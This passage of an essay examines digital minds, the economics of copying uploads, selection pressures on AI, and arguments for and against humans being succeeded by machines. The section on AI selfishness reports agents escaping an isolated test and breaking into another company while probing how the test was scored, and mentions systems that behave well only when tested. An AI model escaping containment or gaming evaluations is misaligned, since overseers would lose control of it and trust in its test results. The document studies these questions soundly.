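The wage would not fall quite to the price of the hardware. Hanson explained to Gizmodo, in *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, that it would also have to cover training and whatever extra it takes to get a second upload to compete for the job. If h is the cost of the hardware, T the cost of training, n the number of trained copies and e the extra payment, then

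$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + e.$$

If training costs $1 million and goes out of date after a year, it adds $100 to each copy's wage for that year when 10,000 copies share the cost, and $100,000 when only ten do. Uploads in rare specialities would therefore earn more, but most of the extra pay would go towards their training.

The weakest part of the example is the fixed $10 billion. Cheaper lawyers would attract new clients, and a growing economy would need more lawyers. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, expects wages to rise while machines make people more productive, then fall when machines can replace them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* allows that technical progress could keep wages steady or even raise them for a time, but expects that in the long run progress will slow and land and energy will become the limits, so human wages will probably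 fall below what people need to live.

Biological humans couldn't live on $1,000 a year, so those who depended on wages would be in danger. Hanson's answer is that people should own assets. If they held shares in the companies that lent money to uploads, their dividends could rise by more than their wages fell. The economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson had nearly agreed that machines would earn only their subsistence and the few humans could stay well off. This would not help people who owned nothing, and would help owners only while the law protected their property.

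Hanson's assumption that uploads come first looks much less likely now than it did in 1994. AI is advancing quickly, while even optimists expect human uploads to take decades. But the wage argument works at least as well for AI. A company can copy an AI without asking whether its life would be worth living, so the only equivalent of the lawyer's minimum wage is the cost of the computer.

### Whether such lives could be good

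Hanson doesn't think that low wages would make uploads miserable. Poverty is terrible for people largely because of hunger, cold and illness, and an upload wouldn't have to suffer any of these. A simulated home with a sea view might cost little more to run than a simulated cell. He also compares an upload who makes many copies to a parent who prefers children to a richer life alone. The copies would have chosen their situation in the sense that the mind they came from agreed to it.

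He doesn't expect the uploads to be as poor as possible either. Selection would favour those who earned the best long-term return, and uploads too tired or unhappy to work well would earn less. They would lose the "frills" and keep only the kinds of leisure that paid for themselves.

Many copies would also have short lives, since a company might make one for an afternoon's work and then delete it. Hanson expects selection to favour uploads who see deletion as no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. Shulman and Bostrom think such a copy might have a particularly strong complaint, because it is an adult who could have lived for centuries but dies within hours.

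In another Econlib article, Caplan expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" people rather than ordinary ones, choosing humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. Much of Hanson's picture of upload society relies on analogies with how humans usually behave, which would be a poor guide to a population copied from a few such people.

Selection also makes the copies' opinion of their lives weak evidence, for the same reason that a person's approval of their implant is weak evidence. Employers would copy people who say life is worth living on low pay, and those who disagree would leave no copies. Some of the satisfied copies could be right about their lives. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant person could copy themselves into "an enormous exploited underclass", and they argue that nobody should create a mind likely to be miserable, even if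 it would consent. Hanson's case is therefore more convincing when it rests on what the copies would experience, such as freedom from pain, than on their willingness to be copied.

### What competition might remove from minds

Bostrom warned in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) that competition might favour minds that lack most of what makes life worth living, even if every step towards them looked like an improvement.

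In his first scenario, uploads replace their skills one at a time. An upload who is mediocre at arithmetic buys a standard arithmetic module. Later she buys modules for language, planning and judging other people, each made by a specialist firm and better than her own ability. People today have to do most of their thinking in one head because brains can exchange information only through slow channels such as speech. Programs with a common format would not have this problem. The most efficient arrangement might then be a network of modules with no person at the centre, and perhaps with no conscious experience anywhere.

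The minds in Bostrom's second scenario stay conscious but give up play, humour, art and friendship. He suggests some of these pastimes evolved partly as displays. A good dancer, for example, shows health and coordination, which are hard to fake. If employers and partners could inspect a mind directly, nobody would need to show off, and a mind that spent its time dancing would lose to one that worked.

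A small advantage would be enough. Suppose that the number of computers is fixed, that 1 per cent of minds have no leisure, and that each month they earn enough to take over 7 per cent more hardware relative to the others. If p is their share, then after t months

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1.07)^t.$$

They would be half of the population in less than six years, and minds with leisure would be down to about 3 per cent after ten years. If the minds replaced themselves every 30 years, as people roughly do, reaching half would take about 2,000 years. Human culture can change many times in 2,000 years and reverse the trend, but it would have far less chance to do so in six.

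Neither scenario is certain, even under fierce competition. Play may be useful for learning, and a mind that never lets its attention wander may miss new ideas. Bostrom acknowledged that the most efficient bundle of skills might be about the size of a human mind. And if consciousness is part of how a brain combines information, modules that did the same might be conscious too.

A group's share of the population can also fall without the group dying out. In a growing economy, uploads who liked music could become a smaller part of the population and still be richer and more numerous every year. Their survival would be at risk once growth reached its physical limits, because any hardware one lineage gained would then have to come from another. Even then, secure property could protect them if they owned their computers outright and could live on less than they earned.

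### A single coordinating power and its danger

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligence. It could tax minds that had given up everything but work, subsidize those that hadn't, and limit how many copies anyone made. A country acting alone would find this difficult, because it would bear the costs and fall behind countries without such rules.

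To do this, the singleton would have to know who was making copies anywhere in the world and be able to stop them. If it were cruel or mistaken, people would have nowhere to flee and no rival government whose example could show that another policy worked better. Rafferty's worry that implants could make a dictatorship permanent applies more strongly to a government whose officials can be restored from a saved file.

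The case for a singleton is therefore only as strong as the prediction that competition would end badly. If a few rules about property and copying could preserve leisure and consciousness, they would be much safer than a world government with general powers.

### Copies that act as one organism

The officials in the file come from Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads who are each ready to be deleted for the group's aims, somewhat as a worker bee dies defending the hive. He thinks such groups would outcompete uploads who wanted to stay alive.

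The first advantage of superorganisms is that their members could always work at their best. People are much less productive when they are tired or bored. A superorganism could save a member's state when she was most alert, start a fresh copy from it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might increase output severalfold. A superorganism could also train a thousand copies in a thousand ways, keep the best and delete the rest. An upload who feared deletion would try to escape either scheme.

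Deletion would also keep the members loyal. Copies develop different values as they have different experiences, so the group would replace each one before its values drifted. A government could staff an army or police force with billions of copies of one thoroughly tested officer.

Shulman imagines two countries, either of which could destroy the other but would lose 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would regard this as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might accept it because copying could replace the dead. If its numbers doubled monthly, it would recover in a little over three months.

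Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are harder to achieve than Shulman supposes. Families and small firms inspire strong loyalty, but nations inspire much less, even though evolution has had a long time to solve this problem. Copies also become better at their jobs by adapting to them. If a company keeps deleting its copies and starting again from a single version, it loses what they learned, and the version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist.

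Hanson adds that contracts could achieve most of the gains. An upload could agree before copying that the copy would have a certain budget and would end when the money ran out. Two copies could trade or share a computer under ordinary property law without being devoted to the same cause. Hanson argues persuasively that these arrangements would limit the size of superorganisms. His reply is weaker where contracts are hard to enforce, as in war or a coup, which is when a superorganism would be most dangerous.

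Shulman also suggests that two rival countries could jointly inspect a team of copies from both sides and let it monitor a treaty. If the team returned to its saved state after every inspection, neither country would have to fear that the team had carried away military secrets. The same technique could enforce limits on copying or support a permanent tyranny.

### Whether selection would make AI selfish

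Companies can already copy AI systems, so selection among them could begin before people can be uploaded. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this selection would work against people. In slides with the same title (2024), he reasons that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will tend to be selfish.

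*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AI's influence at the expense of humans, whatever the AI intends. An AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor counts as selfish, because people lose some control over what goes on inside the successor.

An equation by the geneticist George Price makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. If copies inherit a trait z exactly, and w is the number of copies that each system leaves, the average of the trait changes in one generation by

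$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI systems are selfish. If selfish systems leave three copies each and the others leave one, the selfish share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If developers reverse those numbers, the share falls to 25 per cent. Whether selection favours selfish systems therefore depends on what determines how many copies an AI leaves.

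Boudry and Friederich base their reply in *The Selfish Machine?* on this point. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people with foresight decide which animals breed. HumanProgress gives the example of dogs, which are friendly in most breeds because breeders would not tolerate aggression. Customers likewise want AI that obeys them, so even a ruthless market might favour docile systems. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about "feral" AI, which reproduces and competes without human control.

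But breeders don't always choose well. They gave bulldogs faces so flat that many can hardly breathe, because buyers liked the look. Companies may select AI that pleases its users or cuts costs, even if this harms everyone else. They also have to judge AI by its behaviour, so a system that behaves well only during tests would pass them. Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that developers may be unable to see how their systems work inside, but points out that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing genetics.

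In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment decides what survives. They are more worried than Boudry that a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem one. According to Stuff, they suggest that an AI could work out which abilities it needs to replicate, then find the code for them and add it to itself. Bacteria do something similar when they take in genes from one another, which is much faster than waiting for a useful mutation.

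Boudry also doubts that present AI has interests of its own. A gene that helps an animal deceive predators spreads as a result, but an AI that deceives a user gains no offspring by it. Some of his readers responded by citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test and broke into the company Hugging Face. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. So AI can evade control without having been selected for survival, which makes Boudry's argument less reassuring. But the incident isn't evidence for Hendrycks's mechanism either, because the agents' success did not lead to descendants.

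The domestication reply is a good one for AI that people train and copy, but it would not apply in the same way to uploads. A company that copied uploads would be starting with minds that, like wild animals, already had drives from evolution, including a wish to survive and a taste for status.

### Votes and incomes for copies

Someone who could copy minds could also win elections. In a country with 50 million voters, a single loyal supporter, copied so that the total doubled every month, would become 67 million after 26 months. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, a society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate how minds are made.

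A basic income has the same problem. Suppose a government divides $1 trillion a year among 100 million people, who get $10,000 each. If 900 million copies join them, everyone gets $1,000. A copy whose computer costs $100 a year could live well on that, but a human would starve. Paying each recipient according to how much they would benefit would be worse for humans. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one.

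These sums matter only if copies have a claim to votes and money, which depends partly on whether they are conscious. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* distinguishes one mind with an exceptionally strong claim from many minds whose ordinary claims add up. Limits on copying could prevent the problem of many minds, but would do nothing about a single mind with an exceptional claim, such as one that benefited far more from each dollar than any human could.

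Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise over resources, in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, even that small share would still be worth a hundred times today's entire economy. The bargain would be hard to keep once humans were a tiny and much slower minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it, and they discuss at length whether it would be wrong to design minds to agree.

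### Which assumptions could fail

Hanson's and Bostrom's predictions share four assumptions: hardware is scarce, anyone may enter the market, copies inherit the traits that made the original successful, and nobody can enforce a limit on copying.

Scarce hardware makes minds compete, but cheaper hardware alone would not stop wages from falling. Shulman expects owners to keep making copies until the rising rent for a computer equals the falling wage of the mind running on it. Most of that mind's wage would then go to the computer's owner, whatever the rent is. Law could change this by giving every new mind ownership of the hardware it runs on, though physics would still limit how many minds could exist.

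Free entry is easier to restrict. Governments already license doctors and lawyers, and Hanson expects some families of copies to decide centrally how many to make, to keep their price up. He also accepts that minimum-wage laws could raise pay, though employers might then move the work to a country without them, which for digital workers might take no longer than sending a file.

Exact copies would inherit traits almost perfectly, which would make selection between lineages very efficient. Selection within a lineage would at first have no differences to act on, because all the copies would be the same. Hanson thinks members of a family of a million copies would try hard to differ from one another, as he says twins do when they grow up together. Rules could also break the link between traits and reproduction. If a lottery awarded the right to make a copy, a workaholic would be no more likely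 to leave copies than a musician, and the covariance in Price's equation would be about zero.

The last assumption matters most, because the other remedies all depend on enforcement. Secret copying on a small scale would be very hard to prevent, especially with encryption. Hanson imagines pirates who steal one copy of an upload, make millions more from it, and put them to work as slaves. But millions of fast minds would need a great deal of equipment and electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to find a population large enough to change wages or elections than a single stolen file.

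### Rules for copying

Shulman and Bostrom test a rule for digital minds by asking whether humans would accept it in similar circumstances. They imagine that anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Almost any country would restrict reproduction, since a few irresponsible people could bankrupt the country. By this test, limits on copying digital minds need not be prejudice against them.

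| Proposed rule | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The maker pays a bond for each new mind | Destitute copies | Favours rich makers |
| A quota of permits | Runaway growth in numbers | Illegal copying |
| Copies share the original's vote | Buying elections with copies | Copies grow into different people |
| A tax on uploads and copies | Losses to people who live on wages | Takes money from the poorest minds |
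| Inspection of large computers | Hidden populations and abuse | Gives inspectors great power |
| A ban on releasing self-replicating AI | Feral evolution | One violation could be enough |

At a return of 4 per cent, the $500,000 bond would pay a copy $20,000 a year even if wages fell to the cost of its computer. It would also make copying so expensive that the number of copies would grow much more slowly. Shared votes would remove the reason for making copies to win elections, but they would be unfair to a copy who had lived apart from the original for fifty years. They also wouldn't cover designed minds, which have no original to share a vote with. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects more broadly that Bostrom and Shulman are adapting human rights to minds for which the underlying concepts may not work at all.

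Hanson would rather tax copies than ban them, and give the money to people who lose from the change. He argues that a ban in one country would only delay uploading and make its arrival more sudden and less equal. Computers would be cheaper by then, so billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might take nearly all the jobs before anyone else could compete. He also warns that very heavy taxes, or treating uploads as property, could provoke a revolt. His case is reasonable against a permanent ban but weaker against a slowly rising quota, which would give latecomers time to compete.

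Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry thinks their fears are exaggerated but supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he separates the evolutionary argument from the claim that any intelligent system will seek power, which he considers more doubtful. A ban on uncontrolled replication would be sensible on either view, and it would hinder few legitimate products, since hardly any need to copy themselves without permission.

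The inspection rule would be the hardest to make safe. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that examines a private computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place and then loses its memory of everything else. If its code were public, anyone could check what it could report. Such an inspector would protect privacy better than a human could, but the government that defined the crimes could still abuse it. Countries could probably agree on such a system most easily before any of them had a large population of copies, because afterwards the copies or their owners would have a say in the rules.

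## Whether it matters that our descendants are human

Suppose that countries agree on good rules for copying, that uploads are conscious, and that nobody is pushed into uploading. Over three generations, everyone still chooses to do it. Each generation has fewer children than the last, because people who expect to live for centuries see no need to hurry. Eventually the last baby is born, though nobody knows at the time that it is the last. The uploads carry on, and most of them say they are doing well.

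People arguing about such a future often treat three questions as one: whether it would be wrong to replace humans by force, whether it would be wrong for humans to choose to die out gradually, and whether a world of posthumans would be worse than one with humans in it. The death of a language shows how the answers can differ. A ruler who bans a language wrongs its speakers. If the speakers all decide to raise their children in another language, their own may die without anyone being wronged, but something valuable may still be lost.

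The question of force is the easiest of the three, because killing people to make room for better minds would wrong the people killed, however good those minds were. The three-generation case involves no force, so we can use it to examine the other two questions.

### Children of the mind

Moravec thought machines could be people's heirs because they could inherit what people have learned. He observed that genes usually survive in children and relatives, but "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) called intelligent machines "children of our minds" if they grow from humans, learn human skills and share human goals and values.

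Adoption partly supports Moravec's view, because adoptive parents have real children without passing on genes. But they also know and raise a particular child, and few people will have that relationship with an AI that a company trained. A machine with human skills and alien values would also not fit Moravec's own description of our descendants.

Arena's *The Silicon Man* compares humanity to immigrants who left their old culture behind to give their children a better life. It suggests that building superintelligence could be the purpose of human existence. The essay also discusses a difficulty raised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. People who learned that aliens had bred them for food would know their purpose, but they wouldn't find it a satisfying meaning of life. The essay argues that building superintelligence would be more satisfying, partly because AI learns from nearly everything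 people have written. That makes the purpose grander, but it doesn't give someone who would rather have grandchildren a reason to adopt it.

### Shiller's case for replacement

The most careful argument for letting humanity end comes from Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
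2. They will be able to leave out ageing, cruelty and other human defects, so these minds will have significantly better lives than humans.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support better lives if they went to artificial minds.
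5. Humanity could die out in comfort by having fewer children, so the cost to living people would be low.
6. Once such minds are possible, people should therefore bring about human extinction.

Shiller claims only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do. He rules out killing anyone and doesn't want to bar anyone from having children.

Shiller supports the third premise by comparing it with one that most people accept, that nobody should enrich themselves when the loss to future generations is far greater. Harm to those generations can't easily explain this duty, because a large policy also affects who meets whom and when they conceive, and therefore who is born. After a century of pollution, the people alive will be different from those who would have lived in a cleaner world. If their lives are worth living, they can't say that the pollution made them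 worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Shiller concludes that the duty must be to avoid choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, and that it is then hard to explain why people should avoid lowering future well-being but needn't raise it.

Shiller answers three objections to replacing humans with artificial minds. The first is that struggle and imperfection make life better. He replies that designers could give their creations exactly as much imperfection as is good for them, and points out that nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that they will later appreciate being solvent. The second is that we should perfect humans rather than replace them. He expects designing new minds to be easier than repairing evolved ones, and adds that even perfected humans would need food and space. The third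 is that humans are valuable for the sake of diversity. He replies that artificial minds could be more varied, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

That last concession weakens his case for extinction. Suppose that humans keep a share f of all resources, and that a unit of resources produces well-being h when humans use it and a larger amount a when artificial minds do. Compared with complete replacement, the fraction of well-being lost is

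$$f\left(1-\frac{h}{a}\right).$$

If humans kept 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent of the possible total would be lost, however much better the artificial lives were. Someone who wanted the greatest possible total might still object, since 1 per cent of an enormous total is enormous. But the third premise requires only great improvements at little sacrifice, and almost all of the improvement is possible without ending human births.

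The fifth premise is also doubtful, because people who want grandchildren, or want humanity to continue, would lose something even if they died in comfort. Shiller compares such attachments to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. He is more sympathetic to doubts about the first premise, and calls it very reasonable to think that nobody could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. He accepts that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

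### Succession as fate and as progress

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which software learns from rewards), thinks humans will lose control of the future whatever they decide. He gives four reasons in Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025): no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He expects the successors to be AI or "augmented humans", so people who had merged with AI could be among them.

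The last step is less certain than Sutton suggests. The most intelligent people don't run most governments, because power also depends on numbers, property and law. A superintelligence might have a large enough advantage to overcome these. That would not make its rule good, and Sutton agrees that succession could turn out badly.

He still encourages people to welcome it. He calls plants, animals and humans replicators, meaning that they can make more of themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds would be different because their makers would understand them and could improve them deliberately. He ranks the shift to designed minds with the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. He says it is "our choice" whether to be proud of such minds as offspring or horrified by them.

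Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. This is a good answer to Sutton, because calling AI our offspring doesn't show how it would behave. It also counts against the view that the future will be fine as long as humans are in charge.

Sutton said in the same interview that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, since it would then happen even to people who object. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* also quotes him as saying that AI may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist".

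Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that they would prefer it to humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes a symposium he organized on the idea in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they didn't necessarily agree with him. Faggella told the audience that consciousness is a flame and that humanity may not be the best torch to carry it. He thought tying morality to "23 chromosomes" forever was too narrow.

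This argument needs a standard of value that doesn't depend on what humans care about. Faggella calls his "potentia". *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, objects that such standards give absurd results at the extreme. If complexity is what matters, for instance, the best possible universe is random noise, by one mathematical definition of complexity. In another of the essay's examples, someone offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that are greener and livelier than the original. A person who prefers the real trees doesn't have to be able to define what the plastic ones lack.

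One reader replied by describing a better forest, with trees as tall as redwoods, peaches and walnuts to pick, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no mosquitoes. Most people would probably like it, so wanting improvement isn't foolish in itself. But the reader judged the forest by what people enjoy, and didn't want to replace every existing forest with it. Faggella's successor could be better by a standard that gives no weight to what people enjoy.

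### Merging as a middle way

Merging seems to avoid the choice between stopping AI and giving way to it. Altman expected humans to be the first species to design its own descendants. If people become the successors, they don't have to hand the world to strangers. The new minds would start with human memories and attachments, and each person could decide whether to merge.

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that merging with AI would amount to replacing humans. Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants because the people who use them remain human. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories directly, so Torres considers them a new species of "digital posthumans". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) says that Altman's proposal for avoiding extinction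 would itself make humans extinct.

The charge applies to uploading and to complete replacement of the brain, but not to implants, whose users are still *Homo sapiens* and can still have children. Even with uploading, a species can end without anyone dying early. Biologists call it pseudoextinction when one species gradually evolves into another, because the old species is gone but its line of descent is unbroken. The three-generation case is similar if people survive uploading, but if the bodily view of identity is right, everyone in that case dies, and the uploads are new individuals who remember being them.

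Torres raises a stronger objection by asking who would be allowed to merge and what would happen to everyone else. Torres expects billionaires to keep the digital world for themselves, since they already live in gated communities and build bunkers. That is a guess about their motives, and a company selling uploads might want as many customers as possible. Torres also says that people left behind will face slavery and elimination "by Altman's own account". But in the 2016 interview behind this claim, Altman predicted that if nobody merged, either humans would enslave AI or AI would enslave humans. He did not describe how merged people would treat the rest.

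A merge might also leave fewer people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) points to stories in which couples fuse into a single mind, and suggests that people under pressure from powerful AI might want to do the same. Two lovers might both be delighted at the prospect of merging completely, but only one person would be left to enjoy the result. If this became common, humanity could shrink to a handful of minds without anything that people recognized as a death.

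### Human nature and equal rights

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights depend on a shared human nature. He reasoned that everyone, whatever their skin colour, talents or social class, has some essential human quality that entitles them to a minimum of respect. He called this quality "Factor X" and thought it came from the whole set of human capacities, including reason and emotion, rather than from any single trait. If technology gave some people a different nature, they might claim more rights than everyone else. In 2004 he wrote that equality could be the first victim of transhumanism.

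Bostrom argued in 2005 that humans and posthumans could both have dignity. People already differ enormously in strength and intelligence, and modern states give them the same vote. A being that can suffer and make plans seems to have a claim to respect whether or not it is human. This is a good moral argument, but it doesn't entirely remove the political danger, because the differences could become much larger than any that now exist between adults. People who could think a thousand times faster than their neighbours might sincerely believe that their neighbours shouldn't vote.

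In the three-generation case, Fukuyama's objection applies mainly to the middle period, when uploads and biological humans live side by side. Once everyone has uploaded, they may again be roughly equal. His argument therefore supports strong protection for people who upload last or never, but is less relevant to whether the final society is bad.

### Being designed by someone else

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing their children's genes for enhancement. In *The Future of Human Nature* (published in German in 2001), he argued that people need to see their lives as their own work and themselves as the equals of those who came before them. A teenager can argue with the way her parents raised her and eventually reject it, but she can't do that with a genetic programme they fixed before she was born. She doesn't choose natural genes either, but they come from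 chance, so they don't make her the product of another person's plan.

An AI developer controls far more of a new mind than a parent choosing genes would. The developer could let the mind rewrite itself when it grew up, but the mind would decide what to rewrite using desires the developer had chosen. Uploading an adult is different, because the upload keeps a character that nobody designed. Habermas's argument therefore has little force against the people in the three-generation case who upload themselves, but it would have much more if uploads went on to produce new minds by editing and design.

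Critics of Habermas reply that parents already shape children in ways the children can't undo, for instance by choosing their first language. Habermas may exaggerate the difference between genes and upbringing, but a designer could make a mind that approves of its designer, whereas teaching a child French doesn't make her approve of her parents.

### Catholic objections

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, says that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, a unity of body and soul. It regards AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. On this view, a working copy of someone's brain would not be that person, whatever the copy reported, so the three-generation case ends with everyone dead and machines in their place.

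*Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), by the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican's doctrinal office, responds to transhumanism and posthumanism by defending human life as a gift and a vocation. It rejects the idea that people should treat their nature as raw material and try to overcome it. The commission's documents don't have the authority of a papal encyclical, but this one fits long-standing teaching. *Donum Vitae*, a 1987 instruction, holds that a child is a gift and should come from the union of its parents, never from manufacture. The Church supports technology that heals, so it has no such objection to a speech implant for a paralysed man.

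In a 2023 Commonweal essay, the Protestant theologian Gilbert Meilaender similarly argues that both technological utopias and opposition to having children come from a fear of the messy, imperfect human body.

These arguments will not persuade people who deny that humans have souls or receive their lives from God. But part of the Catholic view has secular support. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on a living body, and if he is right, mass uploading would also be a catastrophe. Habermas defends birth against manufacture without appealing to religion. Someone who accepts the religious premises can also answer Shiller's offer of better lives by saying that people shouldn't exchange a gift for something better.

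### Attachment without superiority

A person can want humanity to continue without believing that humans are better than everyone else. Agar compares this to parents' love for their own child. The No Set Gauge essay *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* defends a similar attachment to one's own line of descent. It says you may have goals "just because you have them" and needn't apologize to the universe because someone could put your atoms to better use.

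The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a further reason in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He imagined that everyone becomes infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, but nobody dies any sooner. He thought many people would lose interest in medical research, politics and even art, because much of what they value depends on others coming after them. If he is right, people today have a stake in the future that doesn't depend on how happy its inhabitants are. Uploads could preserve much of what Scheffler thought people would miss by continuing the research and remembering human songs, but a population of copies would lack newcomers who had to learn everything for the first time.

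Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, puts partiality into a formula. He developed it mainly for AI, but applies it to people as well. An agent u values an outcome at

$$S_u=\sum_i c_u(i)\,w(i),$$

where w is how well each being is doing and c is how closely it is connected to the agent, through shared memories, traits and relationships. Setting c to 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else gives pure selfishness, and setting it to 1 for everyone gives complete impartiality. Suppose that a woman gives human descendants a weight of 0.2 and unrelated artificial minds 0.05. She will then prefer the human future unless the artificial minds would be more than four times as well off. Partiality of this kind can be outweighed, which distinguishes it from a belief that only humans count.

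It also doesn't always favour biological humans. If her daughter uploads and remembers their whole life together, the upload may be more closely connected to her than a human descendant a thousand years from now. One commenter on the No Set Gauge essay felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years in the future than to an AI civilization. Someone who loves particular people could therefore accept the three-generation case, while someone who loves human bodies and childhood would see it as a great loss.

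In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk's preference for humans "speciesism", likening it to racism. The comparison is fair if the preference is used to excuse cruelty to conscious machines, but declining to hand over our future to them is much more like preferring to have one's own children. Another commenter raised a harder objection, asking why AI shouldn't be just as attached to its own kind and take everything. Partiality can justify humans in wanting to continue, but if AI is equally entitled to it, both sides still need rules for sharing the world.

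### Consent across generations

The people who upload in the three-generation case consent, at least if they understand that they might not survive. A company that hides this risk wrongs them. The children they never conceive can't be victims, because those children never exist. Complaints could come from existing children, people who decline to upload, and people who live later.

Children of merged parents can't consent to implants, and some changes can't wait until they are adults, because young brains adapt to devices more readily. Parents already make such decisions about cochlear implants, which also work better early. A cochlear implant gives a deaf child more options, but an implant that tied a healthy child's thinking to a particular AI could leave the child with fewer. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's interest in keeping such options a "right to an open future".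 Under that right, parents could choose treatment and removable aids, but they couldn't upload a child or permanently join its mind to a machine, except perhaps to save its life.

People who decline to merge may suffer even if no one breaks a promise to them. With 0.2 children per woman, each generation would be about a tenth the size of the one before. Starting from a generation of 2 billion, the third after it would have 2 million people, scattered across the world. Someone who wanted a family might be unable to find a partner, a midwife or a school with other pupils. Uploads would wrong these people by taking their land or by closing hospitals that the uploads could easily afford to keep open, but not merely by leaving, just as young people don't wrong their village by moving to the city. Economic pressure could also make the choice to merge much less free.

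Closing off birth for later generations is harder to justify. An upload in the year 2400 might want to raise a human child but find that nobody had kept any eggs, sperm or medical knowledge. That upload exists and has lost an option, so the non-identity problem doesn't defeat its complaint. A copy might have inherited its original's agreement to give up birth, but a newly designed mind never made such an agreement. Preserving the means of reproduction would cost very little compared with the value of the option. It might not be enough, though, because the first child born after a long gap would grow up without other human children. A community of people who still had children would protect the option better than stored eggs and sperm.

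The case of the unnoticed last birth also shows a gap in individual consent, because every family decided about its own children but nobody decided to end the species. Governments could at least publish the number of births and hold a public debate well before it reached zero. The debate could lead them to offer money and land to people who wanted children, but they shouldn't force anyone to bear them.

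### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that most people like medical implants but dislike the idea of going much further. In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults several questions about brain chips. In 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans about extinction, and the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, asked them about banning conscious AI.

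| Survey | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2021 | Would widespread use of brain chips to process information far more quickly and accurately be good or bad for society? | 13% good, 56% bad, 31% unsure |
| Pew, 2021 | Would you want such a chip yourself? | 20% yes, 78% no |
| Pew, 2021 | Do you favour brain chips that help paralysed people move? | 77% in favour |
| YouGov, 2023 | How concerned are you that AI could end the human race on Earth? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
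| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Do you support a global ban on developing sentience in AI? | 69% in support |

About 60 per cent of Pew's respondents also thought that people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread. Opinions about a product nobody can buy may change once it exists, as they did with test-tube babies. The Sentience Institute asked people whether they agreed with a statement, which tends to produce more agreement than offering a neutral choice between two options. None of these questions was about a voluntary handover to happy successors, so they can't show how many people would accept Shiller's conclusion.

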